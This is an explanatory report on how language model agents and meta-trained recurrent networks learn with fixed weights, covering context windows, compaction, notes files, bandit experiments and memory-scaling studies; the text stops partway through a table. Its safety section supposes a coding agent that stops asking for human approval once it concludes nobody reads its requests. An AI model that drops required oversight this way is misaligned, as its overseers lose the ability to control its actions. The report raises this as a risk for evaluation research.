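# Context windows, compaction and notes as the memory for learning inside language model agents

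## What an inner learner is and why it needs memory

A language model agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, with a large language model choosing each action. The model reads some text, picks an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and picks again. A run can last minutes or many hours. The model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, normally stay the same throughout the run. The agent may still get better at its task by finding out something about it and acting on that. Because the weights are fixed, the agent has only a few places to keep what it finds out: the text in front of the model, a summary of older text, and files that the agent writes for itself.

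The idea that a network can learn without any change to its weights comes from reinforcement learning research that predates these agents. In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network's policy, its rule for choosing actions, makes rewarded actions more likely. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why this training is slow. Each adjustment has to be small, because large ones overwrite what the network learned earlier. A generic network also starts with hardly any assumptions about its task, so it needs a lot of data to rule out wrong hypotheses.

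### Two loops

Suppose the trainer draws a new task each time from a family of related tasks. Botvinick and colleagues describe the learning that results as two loops. The outer loop adjusts the weights a little after each task, too slowly to solve any single one, so the weights come to reflect what the tasks have in common. In the inner loop, the network has to work out what is particular to the current task.

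In symbols, write θ for the weights. At step t the network receives an observation o(t), along with its own previous action a(t−1) and the reward r(t−1) that followed. It combines these with its state h(t−1), which is everything from the past that can still affect its next output:

h(t) = f_θ( h(t−1), o(t), a(t−1), r(t−1) )

An inner learner is a procedure that a network with fixed weights runs, and that uses experience of a task to improve the network's behaviour on that task. The action a(t) depends on h(t). Outer training changes the weights θ, but only h changes within a task, so any learning during the task has to take place in h.

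An old experiment on monkeys shows what the state has to do. The psychologist Harry Harlow, whose work Botvinick and colleagues retell, put two unfamiliar objects in front of a monkey and let it grab one. Under one object lay food, under the other nothing. He offered the same pair for six rounds, sometimes swapping left and right, and then brought out a new pair. After many pairs the monkeys had worked out that the food always stayed with the same object, and from then on a single grab was enough to tell them which object to prefer. Each pair is a task instance, one particular version of a task with a hidden feature to discover. Each grab is an attempt. (Papers call an attempt an episode or a trial, and some use the two words the opposite way round from others.)

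In the monkey's place, a network with fixed weights and no state would choose based only on the two objects in view. Because the objects are new, it would be right half the time in every round, including the sixth, and would get food in three of the six rounds on average. A network that remembers where the food was has to guess only in the first round and is right in the other five, so it averages five and a half. Outer training cannot raise the first network to that score, because its small corrections arrive after the network has acted and mostly concern pairs that will never come back.

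The memory need not be large. In this example, the learner only needs to remember which object hid the food, and can forget the positions and the order of events. A compressed record that supports equally good decisions as the full record is called a sufficient statistic. Its minimum size depends on the task, and for many tasks nobody knows in advance what it should contain.

### Three conditions

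The best-known statement of when inner learners arise comes from a theory of the brain. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, with colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to operate as a learning system in its own right. They started from three premises:

- the system is a recurrent network, meaning one that feeds its own activity back to itself from step to step, and its inputs include its past actions and rewards;
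- reinforcement learning adjusts its weights;
- it faces a series of related tasks and not a single one.

They claimed that these conditions together are sufficient for one learning algorithm to produce a second, more efficient one. To support this, they trained small recurrent networks on simple choice problems and then froze the weights. On new problems, the networks still explored the options and settled on the better one. Because the weights were frozen, the algorithm that had set them could not be doing this learning. On one task, the network's own learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than that algorithm's.

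Recurrence is only one way to provide a state. Botvinick's group reported much the same effect in networks that store records in separate memory slots, so the conditions are usually summarized as memory, training by reinforcement learning, and related tasks. This report focuses on memory because developers already train language models by reinforcement learning on large collections of related tasks, while how much an agent can remember, and for how long, varies greatly between systems.

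### The dispute of 2020

In 2020 Adam Scholl wrote about the paper and an interview with Botvinick on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. He described the result as one learning algorithm giving rise to another without anyone planning it, and called it a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. Mesa-optimization is when a trained model is itself an optimizer, and such a model may pursue a different objective from the one its trainers rewarded. Scholl took the paper as tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards such models.

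Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that readers were treating elementary theory as a discovery. He argued that when an agent cannot see which option gives the most reward, the best policy has to keep track of past rewards. Reinforcement learning, when it works, finds policies close to the best one, so a network trained successfully on such problems will keep track of past rewards. Anyone who knew the theory should have predicted this. The same holds wherever an agent sees only part of what matters (partial observability), because good actions then depend on history. Shah added caveats, including that reinforcement learning often fails without heavy tuning. He accepted the phrase "learning algorithm" and agreed that the learning happens in the network's activity, but he objected to people changing their view of the risks because of it.

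Scholl asked why, in that case, experienced machine learning researchers had described the finding as new. Shah had no good explanation and granted that this counted against his claim that specialists would find it obvious. But this only slightly weakens the argument itself, because a result can follow from textbook theory and still surprise people who had not made the connection.

Other participants objected that the behaviour reveals little about what happens inside the network. Nevan Wichers pointed out that a crude rule would also adapt, such as taking the option with the best recent record nine times in ten and otherwise picking at random. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term mesa-optimization, also held that the results were not evidence about internal structure. One reply was that researchers had looked inside networks of this kind and argued from their activity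 that they track the sufficient statistics of an ideal Bayesian solution, which takes more than a rule of thumb. That is a fair point against Wichers, but a network can keep careful track of evidence without searching for ways to reach a goal of its own.

A commenter who writes as Vaniver also questioned how much such a network learns. Vaniver distinguished "task location", in which a system already knows what to do in many environments and only has to find out which one it is in, from "task learning", in which it picks up a new ability along the way. The choice problems are examples of task location. Vaniver conceded that the distinction is not sharp, and it matters little for memory, because an agent that forgets which environment it is in has to find out again.

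Networks with memory do improve at a task while their weights stay fixed, and none of the participants denied this. That behaviour alone does not show whether the procedure should be called a separate optimizer. The term "inner learner", as defined above, is deliberately modest and requires improvement from experience but not goals or search.

### The memory of a language model agent

The evidence from Botvinick's group concerns small recurrent networks, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. Most language models are transformers, which usually work from the text so far each time they produce the next token (a word or part of a word). In principle, a large enough transformer with the full history can compute anything that a recurrent network would have stored. But it needs that history, and a transformer that had access to only one token at a time could not adapt to anything.

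The two designs also differ in what controls the memory. In a recurrent network, the weights determine what stays in the state, so outer training can shape the memory. A language model agent's memory also depends on its harness, the program that feeds the model observations, carries out its actions and selects what stays in the context window. Two agents with identical weights but different harnesses can therefore learn very differently over a long run.

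Suppose an agent has to add a feature to a payment program. In the first hour the program's tests fail at random, and after several tries the agent discovers that two of them write to the same temporary file. The tests pass reliably only if it runs them one at a time, so it does that from then on. This is a learned adjustment, meaning a change in behaviour during a run because of something that happened in that run. Five hours later the agent needs to run the tests again.

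If nothing has been lost, the failed runs and the explanation are still in the **context window**, the most text the model can take in at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the text the model trained on. The model's own output also takes up room in it. Agents fill the window quickly. In *Context engineering*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) has an agent compare eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or about 329,000 tokens before the agent writes anything. She also warns that recall becomes less accurate as the window fills, so our coding agent may overlook its lesson even while the text is still there.

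**Truncation** deletes part of the context, usually the oldest, to make room. Some chat programs do this on a rolling basis. The agent then loses the lesson, runs all the tests together, and has to solve the puzzle a second time. A narrower version removes only the output of old tool calls, such as the contents of a file or the log of a test run. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends it for agents that use tools heavily and no longer need the old results. In the version Isabella He describes, a short placeholder replaces each result, while the record of the call and anything the model wrote about it remain. The coding agent would lose the error logs. If it had written the lesson down at the time, it would still have it; otherwise it would have only a list of commands without their outcomes.

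**Compaction** replaces a long context with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model, from which the agent continues. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a developer can request the summary at a chosen moment or have it happen once the context reaches a set number of tokens, and can keep the most recent turns word for word. A lesson from the first hour is no longer in those recent turns, so it survives only if the summary includes it. The summary could preserve the lesson in about a dozen words, such as "Run the tests one at a time, because two share a temporary file," but it might include only "Fixed the failing tests." Isabella He calls compaction "lossy by design" and notes that a detail may turn out to matter only after the summary has dropped it. Developers can write their own instructions for the summary, but they have to guess what their agent will need.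 They also cannot always check the result, since OpenAI returns its compacted context in encrypted form and does not intend people to read it.

A **notes file** is text that the agent writes outside its context and can read again later. The agent does this through a memory tool, such as Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which lets the model create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. If the agent writes "run tests one at a time" in such a file, the lesson survives truncation and compaction and remains available in later sessions. A new session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, otherwise starts with an empty context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two things that carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes, and notes that Claude writes for itself based on corrections and preferences. A note helps only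 if the agent thinks to write it and later reads it. It can also become outdated. If a colleague later gives each test its own temporary file, the tests no longer need to run one at a time, and following the note only slows the agent down.

### Why this matters for safety

Many of the tests that developers and outside evaluators run on a model are short, so they show only how it behaves near the start of a run. An agent that adapts may act differently after six hours, even though its weights have not changed. Suppose the coding agent has been told to ask a person before it changes the payment records, and over an afternoon every request is approved within a second. The agent may conclude that nobody is reading the requests and stop asking. A twenty-minute test would contain too few requests to reveal this pattern. Similarly, Vaniver argued in 2020 that a safety case based on what a system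 cannot do is weaker if the system can learn while running.

How long such a change lasts depends on the memory. With plain truncation, the agent may go back to asking for approval once the afternoon's events have left its context window. A summary containing "approval is automatic" preserves the habit without the observations behind it, so the agent is less able to notice that the situation has changed. In a notes file, the same sentence reaches tomorrow's session and any other agent that reads the directory. Notes have one advantage for oversight, which is that a person can open the file and delete the sentence. According to Anthropic's announcement of its memory tool, the files are stored on the developer's own infrastructure.

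Forgetting can also do harm. The instruction to ask first was text from the first hour, so truncation or a careless summary can remove it as easily as the lesson about the tests. Researchers have measured such losses. An agent that has lost the instruction behaves much like one that has learned to ignore it, and telling them apart requires a record of what was in the context at the time.

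## Recurrent networks trained on bandit problems

Bandit problems are among the simplest tasks on which a network with fixed weights can learn, and they are small enough that we can work out exactly what the network has to remember. A player has a limited number of pulls on a few slot machines, called arms, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the player does not know. The arm with the best record so far is the safest choice for the next pull, but a less familiar arm may be better. A set of arms with its hidden probabilities is one task instance, and each pull is an attempt.

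### The network and its state

In November 2016 two groups published nearly the same experiment. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose trained gates control what each unit keeps and what it overwrites. The network had 48 units for the bandit tasks. Before each pull it received the last arm it had pulled, the reward that followed and the number of pulls so far. It computed a probability for each arm from these inputs and its state. On other tasks the inputs also included an observation, which bandits don't provide.

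*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a similar design with 256 units. Its network also received a flag that marked the end of an attempt.

Both groups let the state carry over from one attempt to the next while the network worked on one task instance, and wiped it before the next instance began. If they had wiped it after every pull, the network would have known the result of its last pull, which was among its inputs, and nothing about the earlier ones. If they had never wiped it, a good record for the left arm in one instance could have counted in favour of the left arm in the next, whose payout probability had nothing to do with it. (Wang's group calls an instance an episode and a pull a trial, while Duan's group calls an instance a trial and an attempt an episode.)

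These boundaries also affect what outer training encourages. Duan's group trained for the total reward over all attempts at an instance, so a pull that earned nothing could still lead to more reward later if it helped identify the best arm. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2026, describes exploration in this method as implicit, since nobody programs it and the network explores only because doing so raises the total.

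The effect of the carried-over state is easier to see in a maze, where each attempt takes many steps. Duan and colleagues had a network search for a target using only camera images, then put it back in the same maze with the target in the same place. In small mazes it needed an average of 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. Further attempts took about 43 steps, no better than the second, and training had never included more than two attempts. Occasionally the network lost track of the target and searched for it again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

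### Frozen weights against standard algorithms

In Wang and colleagues' main bandit task, each instance had two arms and lasted 100 pulls. They drew the two payout probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained the network on 20,000 instances, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new instances. They tried 100 randomly chosen training settings, picked the five that did best on half of the test instances, and reported the results of those five on the other half.

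Their measure was regret: the payout probability of the better arm minus that of the arm pulled, added up over all pulls. A player who picks at random has an average regret of about 17 over 100 pulls. They compared the network with three standard algorithms:

- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, takes each arm's average payout and adds a bonus that shrinks as the arm collects pulls.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each arm, given its record, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
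- The Gittins index scores each arm separately and includes the value of what further pulls might reveal.

The frozen network had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index. When the researchers trained a network without the reward input, it did no better than chance. Neither arm is better on average across problems, so the weights alone could not favour the right arm in a given problem, and the network's state held no information about rewards.

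Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls. The table gives the average number of wins in five of their nine set-ups.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | RL² network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
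| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could beat the Gittins index in short games because the index is proven optimal only for endless play in which later rewards count for less. The index also had to be approximated.

With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell well behind. Duan's group then trained the same design to imitate recorded play by the Gittins method, and it played as well as that method. Its state was therefore large enough to hold 50 records, but reinforcement learning had failed to find weights that made good use of it. In other agents too, poor learning during a run does not alone show a lack of memory.

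The inner learner can also be better suited to its tasks than a general-purpose algorithm. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the player had five pulls. Nine of ten arms paid 1 and the other paid 5. An eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that paid 5, so 0.2 meant arm two. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then used its other four pulls on the arm that paid 5, for an average total of 20.55. To do this, it needed to remember only a number from one to ten. Someone who ignored the eleventh arm and tried the others one by one until they found the one that paid 5 would average 11. UCB and Thompson sampling could not use the clue from the eleventh arm.

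### What the state has to hold

In the ordinary two-armed problem, the state has to hold more than the name of an arm. Suppose every payout probability was equally likely at the start, and after ten pulls arm A has 6 wins and 2 losses while arm B has 1 win and 1 loss. The chance that an arm pays on its next pull is (its wins + 1) / (its pulls + 2), which is 7/10 = 0.70 for A and 2/4 = 0.50 for B.

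B may still be the better arm, because two pulls provide little evidence. Given B's record, the probability that its true payout rate is below x is 3x² − 2x³. The probability that B is worse than A is the average of this expression over the possible values of A's rate. Given A's record, the average of x² is 28/55 and the average of x³ is 21/55, so the probability that B is worse is (84 − 42)/55 = 42/55. The probability that B is better is therefore 13/55, or about 0.24.

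Whether that chance is worth pursuing depends on how many pulls remain. A player who knew which arm was better would average 0.735 wins per pull, compared with 0.70 for always pulling A. Over 90 more pulls, the difference is about three wins. Trying B lowers the expected wins on the next pull by 0.2, so a few tries may be worthwhile at some point. With five pulls left, knowing the better arm would add less than 0.2 wins in total, so the player should stay with A.

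This calculation uses only four counts, the wins and losses on each of arms A and B. Their sum gives the number of pulls so far. The four counts are therefore a sufficient statistic, and knowing the order of the pulls as well would not improve any decision. In a game of 100 pulls, no count can exceed 100, so each fits in seven bits and all four fit in 28. The full record would take 200 bits, one for the arm and one for the result of each pull.

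If the player replaces the counts with the note "A is better", the note is correct but leaves out how little the player knows about B, which is the reason to keep trying B. Without the counts, the player also cannot tell how much later losses matter. If A loses three times in a row, its estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.54, barely above B's, and B is well worth another try. If A had started with 60 wins and 20 losses, three losses would lower its estimate only from 0.74 to 0.72, but the note would be the same. Summaries written by language models can fail in the same way.

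### Why training produces such a record

Nobody gave these networks a formula for updating estimates. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind explain why training can lead to one anyway. Suppose that a network has to predict tosses of coins with different biases, and that all biases are equally common. Among all the training sequences that begin with six heads and two tails, the next toss is heads 70 per cent of the time. A network that minimizes its average prediction error must therefore answer 0.70 after such a beginning, which is the answer that Bayes' rule gives. In symbols, with θ for the hidden feature of the instance and x for the observations, the best prediction is

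P(next x | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next x | θ, past)

The network learns the result of this sum for each kind of history without computing the sum itself, so it behaves as if it updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Ortega's group extends the argument from predictions to actions, where training must also improve the policy.

The network's memory has to distinguish between pasts that call for different predictions, but it can merge the rest. For example, a coin predictor should make the same prediction after heads then tails as after tails then heads. After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible head counts. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on coin sequences and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

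The group made the comparison by eye, on one very small problem. It also notes that training does not force a network to find the smallest possible record, that separate runs can end up with different records, and that sequences longer than those in training may lead to errors. The theory assumes that training finds the best solution, which the group calls "a very strong assumption". Training did not find the best solution in the fifty-arm result of Duan's group.

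*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) describes the same record as a belief state, a term from the theory of partial observability. A belief state is a probability for each possible hidden situation, given everything the agent has seen. In a bandit, the hidden situation is the set of payout probabilities, and the four counts determine the belief state completely.

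To test whether a network's activations play this role, they trained a second agent, wiping its state after every attempt and telling it which task it was in from the second attempt on. If the ordinary agent carries over a belief about the task and nothing else of use, the two should perform equally well, and they did. In a bandit where one of two arms always won and the other never did, both averaged 9.5 wins out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second.

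Alver and Precup take this as confirmation, but their evidence is too weak for that. Each environment contained only two tasks, so one bit was enough to identify the task, and any agent that played perfectly would have passed the test. The result shows that memory helped the agent as much as being told the task would have, but not how the activations represent a belief.

Their account helps explain some failures that others have reported. Agents of this kind do badly when rewards are rare, since they then have little to update a belief with. One agent that had learned to walk a simulated robot forwards could not adapt to walking it backwards. According to the paper, the agent's state could not form the right belief because walking backwards was not among its training tasks.

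### Imperfect records

A learned record will rarely be exact, so it matters how much reward an approximate one gives up. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) answer this in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. Let h be the full history and z the compressed record. The record is an approximate information state if it meets two conditions for every history and every action:

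1. The expected reward predicted from z differs from the one predicted from h by at most ε.
2. The probabilities of the next observation predicted from z differ from those predicted from h by at most δ, on a suitable measure of distance.

The second condition requires the agent to be able to compute the new record from the old record, its action and the new observation, without the history it has discarded.

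If both errors stay the same over T steps, a policy that is optimal according to the record loses at most 2α compared with the best policy that uses the full history, where

α = Tε + δ · (ρ₂ + … + ρ_T)

ρ_t reflects how much the estimated future reward at step t varies from one record to another. No reward is lost when both errors are zero, as they are with the four counts. In a bandit each win is worth 1, and ρ_t is at most half the number of pulls remaining. The observation is only the win or loss, so an error of ε in the probability of a win makes δ equal to 2ε. The bound on the lost reward is then T(T + 1)ε, which is about ten wins for 100 pulls and an error of 0.001.

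This is a worst case, and the real loss may be far smaller. The formula shows that small errors matter more in long runs, because every remaining decision relies on the record. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) derives a tighter bound than an early version of this theory did.

The note "A is better" fails both conditions. It would also be true if A had 1 win and 2 losses while B had lost all five times. A's chance of paying would then be 0.40, compared with 0.74 after 60 wins and 20 losses, so any single prediction based on the note is off by at least 0.17 in one of these cases. The three losses showed that the note also cannot be updated correctly.

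A record can be enough for the best decisions even if the agent cannot use it to predict everything it will see. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of an environment with two independent parts, only one of which affects the reward. An agent that forgets the other part entirely cannot predict its next observation, but it can still make the best decisions because it can predict its rewards and how its own record will change.

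### Why bandits need so little memory

A small memory is enough for a bandit if it keeps the right quantities. Only a few are needed, partly because the payout probabilities stay the same, so an early win is as informative as a late one. Wang and colleagues also tried bandits whose probabilities jumped during an instance, rarely in some instances and often in others. Totals since the first pull are misleading there because old results go out of date, so a learner has to give recent pulls more weight and estimate how quickly the probabilities are changing. The trained network did this with 48 units and adapted faster in the instances that changed more often.

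Pulling an arm also changes nothing except the player's knowledge. When actions change the player's situation too, there is more to record. Duan and colleagues tested their network on random environments with ten situations and five actions, where each action led to a new situation with unknown probabilities. An exact record would need 500 counts of how often each action led from one situation to another, plus 50 reward totals. With ten attempts per instance, the network scored 156.2, ahead of the best standard algorithm at 150.2. With a hundred attempts, it scored 1,913.7, behind the best standard algorithm at 1,973.9. The group suspects that outer training becomes harder as instances get longer.

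Finally, every instance calls for the same kind of record, so the network has thousands of chances during outer training to learn what to keep. A record that suits one family of problems may not suit another. Wang's group trained some networks on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always added up to one. In such a pair, a loss on A is as good a sign for B as a win on B, so two counts can replace separate counts of wins and losses for each arm. These networks did well on other pairs of that kind, but on independent arms they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. Merging the counts would explain the difference, although the researchers did not look inside the networks to check.

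A coding agent gets less help from its task, because the facts it needs to remember, such as that two tests share a temporary file, differ from one programming job to the next.

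## How much memory a learner needs: three experiments

Few tasks allow the exact calculation that bandits do, so researchers usually have to measure how much memory a learner needs by giving the same kind of learner different amounts of memory and comparing how well it learns. Three experiments from 2022 and 2023 did this on tasks much more complex than bandits, and two papers from 2026 address the same questions with newer designs.

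"More memory" can mean different things in this work, and the results make sense only if we keep three quantities apart:

- State size is how many numbers the network carries forward from the past.
- Span is how many earlier attempts at the current task instance those numbers can reflect.
- Training length is how many attempts at one instance the network had during training.

An agent that kept one number from each of its last hundred attempts would have a much smaller state but a much longer span than an agent that kept only a full video of its last attempt.

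### State size against parameter count

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn to classify images from examples while their weights stay fixed. They scrambled MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to make thousands of tasks, or task instances. For each one, they drew a random matrix and multiplied the pixels of every image by it, which turned each pixel into a mixture of all the original ones. They also shuffled the ten labels, so that the sevens might carry the label 3 in one task and 9 in another.

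The network receives 100 images in a row. With each image it also receives the correct label of the previous one, and it has to predict the label of the current one. In symbols, with x for an image, y for its label and D for a task, training minimizes

J(θ) = average over tasks D of Σ_j loss( f_θ(examples 1 to j−1, x_j), y_j )

On the first image of a new task, the network can only guess. By the last image, it has seen 99 labelled examples and should do better if it has learned from them. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the network receives the right answer after every prediction and never has to choose what to try next. The experiment therefore tests memory but not exploration.

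The trained network's behaviour depended on how many tasks it had trained on. With few tasks, it memorized them all in its weights, and its accuracy did not rise over the sequence. With more tasks, its accuracy rose over the sequence, but only on scramblings from its training. It was using the examples to identify which of its training tasks it had been given, which Vaniver called task location. With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on scramblings that were not in its training. After training only on digits, it could learn from pictures of clothing as well as a network trained on clothing. The change was abrupt. In separate runs with a smaller transformer, some runs near 6,000 tasks ended in memorization and others in general learning, with almost none in between.

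The group then asked which property of a network makes this learning possible. A recurrent network carries forward a fixed amount of information, however long the sequence is. An LSTM with 256 units holds 512 numbers after the first example (256 outputs and 256 memory cells) and still holds 512 after the last. A transformer's state grows with every example. For each item in its context, each layer stores a key, which later items use to find the entry, and a value, which they read from it. The size of the state is therefore proportional to

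key size × number of layers × length of the sequence

In the group's default transformer, each layer stores 256 numbers for each image's keys and 256 for its values. Across four layers, that makes 2,048 numbers per image and about 205,000 for the whole sequence, 400 times as many as the LSTM's state holds.

Parameter count, the number of weights in the network, does not grow in proportion to state size. A longer sequence gives a transformer more state and almost no new weights. Doubling the units of an LSTM doubles its state but quadruples the weights that connect the units to one another. Kirsch and colleagues could therefore vary the two separately. They trained several designs, including an LSTM whose memory is a matrix, with a range of state sizes. Designs with the same state size learned about equally well even when their parameter counts differed widely, and state size predicted performance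 better than parameter count did.

The table shows accuracy after 99 examples for three learners, all tuned on MNIST. Guessing would score 10 per cent. The state sizes follow from the published settings and assume colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Learner | Numbers in the state | MNIST | Fashion MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 512 | 25.39% | 28.12% |
| Gradient descent on a new classifier | 30,730 | 70.31% | 50.78% |
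| Transformer | about 205,000 | 73.70% | 62.24% |

Gradient descent belongs in the table because it is a learning procedure with its own state, the classifier weights, which it adjusts after every example.

Four counts were enough for a two-armed bandit, but in this task the label of a new image depends on how it resembles each of the earlier ones. The pixels are also randomly mixed, so the learner has few clues about which features matter. Even a crude record, such as the average image for each label, takes 30,720 numbers.

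The 48-point gap between the LSTM and the transformer probably overstates the effect of state size. The group used 256 units because larger LSTMs were harder to train, so part of the gap may come from training difficulty. Recurrence itself was not the obstacle, because a network of many small LSTMs with shared weights reached 79.04 per cent on MNIST and beat the transformer. Sharing weights gives that network a large state with few parameters.

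A large state also did not guarantee that the network would learn to use it. With many tasks, the transformer's training stalled for about 35,000 steps before its errors suddenly fell. The researchers shortened the stall with larger batches and removed it by keeping the labels in one fixed order for part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize first. Duan's group had a similar problem with the fifty-arm bandit.

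### How many attempts the context must span

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how far back a learner's memory has to reach, which image classification cannot show because it has no repeated attempts. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of about 2,000 tasks and saved everything it did, from its first aimless moves to its final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to imitate the algorithm by predicting each action from the part of the history just before it.

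The algorithm improved over each history, so the best prediction of its next action is the action of a slightly better player than the one in the context. To predict well, a transformer has to work out how good the recent play was and how it would improve. The researchers trained the transformer only to imitate the algorithm, never to maximize reward. They then froze its weights and let it act on new tasks, with its own actions and rewards filling the context, and it improved from attempt to attempt.

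Most of the tests took place in small grid rooms. In Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid. In Dark Key-to-Door, it has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be on any of the 81 squares, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The agent observes only its own coordinates, so it has to find the locations by walking onto them and then remember them for the next attempt.

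Laskin and colleagues trained versions with contexts of different lengths. The first signs of learning appeared when the context was about as long as one attempt, and near-optimal learning needed two to four attempts. (Their text names Dark Room as the setting and the caption of their graph names Dark Key-to-Door, so four attempts could mean 80 steps or 200.)

Simple arithmetic explains the threshold at one attempt. Suppose an attempt has L steps and the context holds the last c steps. An event at step s of one attempt then stays in the context until step

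s − (L − c)

of the next attempt. Take Dark Key-to-Door, where L is 50, and suppose the agent finds the key at step 12.

- If the context holds 25 steps, the result is 12 − 25 = −13. The discovery has dropped out before the next attempt begins, and the agent has to search again. Only events from the second half of an attempt reach the next one, and none of them lasts beyond its first half.
- If the context holds 50 steps, the discovery stays until step 12 of the next attempt, which is about as long as the agent needs to walk back to the key.
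- If the context holds 150 steps, the discovery stays until step 12 of the fourth attempt.

The researchers do not explain why two to four attempts worked better than one. A likely reason is that a failed attempt shows where the key is not, and a single attempt can rule out only part of the room. The transformer also has to recognize how play is improving, which is easier with several attempts to compare.

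Tests in the grid rooms ran for 1,000 attempts, far more than any of these contexts could hold. The agent kept its skill because each successful attempt put the location of the key back into the context. A lesson that an agent doesn't act out isn't renewed this way. Suppose the coding agent from the start of this report learns that a certain command deletes its work, and avoids the command from then on. Avoiding it leaves no new record of the reason, so under plain truncation the reason would eventually drop out of the context. The agent might then run the command again, though this is an inference, since nobody tested such a lesson in the grid rooms.

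A long context did not produce learning by itself. The researchers trained the same transformer, with the same long contexts, on expert play only. It failed to explore or improve in most settings, because every player in its training data already knew where the goal was. The number of training tasks also mattered. In Dark Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not learn on new tasks, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

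A transformer's larger state did not always help either. An LSTM with 512 units also learned from imitating the same histories, though consistently less well than the transformer. But when Laskin and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation, following the RL² method from the bandit experiments, a transformer only matched the LSTM's final score in Dark Room and was less stable. The goal in Dark Room has 81 possible positions, so its location can be stored in seven bits, and a large state helps little once the agent has found it.

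### How many attempts training has to include

The largest of the three experiments used reinforcement learning throughout and varied state size, span and training length. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and must experiment to find out which objects to combine. Some wrong combinations ruin the attempt by using up an object the agent needs.

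An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. During training the agent had one to six attempts at each task instance and kept its memory between them, as in the bandit experiments. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks. Its score rose with further attempts on more than 80 per cent of these tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players.

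The group compared three kinds of memory in networks with the same number of parameters. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in this world. A recurrent network that could also look up 64 of its own earlier activations, taken from every eighth step, did nearly as well as the best design, a transformer variant called Transformer-XL. Since the networks were the same size, the difference came from the memory. This agrees with what Kirsch and colleagues found and extends it to reinforcement learning, although the group trained each version only once. Scores also rose when the group enlarged the transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and they rose most when the agent had many attempts.

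#### Lengthening the memory

Transformer-XL keeps a cache of what went into each of its layers at the last M steps. A layer can look directly at those M steps and no further. But each cached entry above the bottom layer already contains information from the M steps before it, so information can travel further back by one hop per layer. With L layers, the effective memory is up to

M × L steps

The group varied M from 100 to 700 in a six-layer network, which gave an effective memory of 600 to 4,200 steps. Longer memory raised scores, especially on the hardest tasks and when the agent had many attempts.

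Part of this gain is surprising, because five attempts take at most 1,500 steps, which an effective memory of 1,800 steps already covers, yet scores after five attempts kept rising as the memory grew to 4,200. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the agent finds it easier to use entries it can look up directly than information that reaches it through other entries. With an effective memory of 1,800 steps, the agent can look directly at only 300, which is one attempt of the longest kind. With 4,200, it can look directly at 700, or a little more than two such attempts.

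#### Lengthening the training

Agents trained on up to six attempts kept improving well past six in the tests, but stopped after about 13. To find out why, the researchers changed the training length and the memory separately. They raised the maximum number of attempts in training from 6 to 24. They also stretched the effective memory from 1,800 steps to 7,200 without extra computation, by having a small recurrent network read every step first and the transformer keep only a fraction of its outputs. Each output the transformer kept also carried information about recent steps, including those whose outputs were dropped. Adding the recurrent network but keeping all its outputs made little difference.

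| Attempts per instance in training | Memory of 1,800 steps | Memory of 7,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
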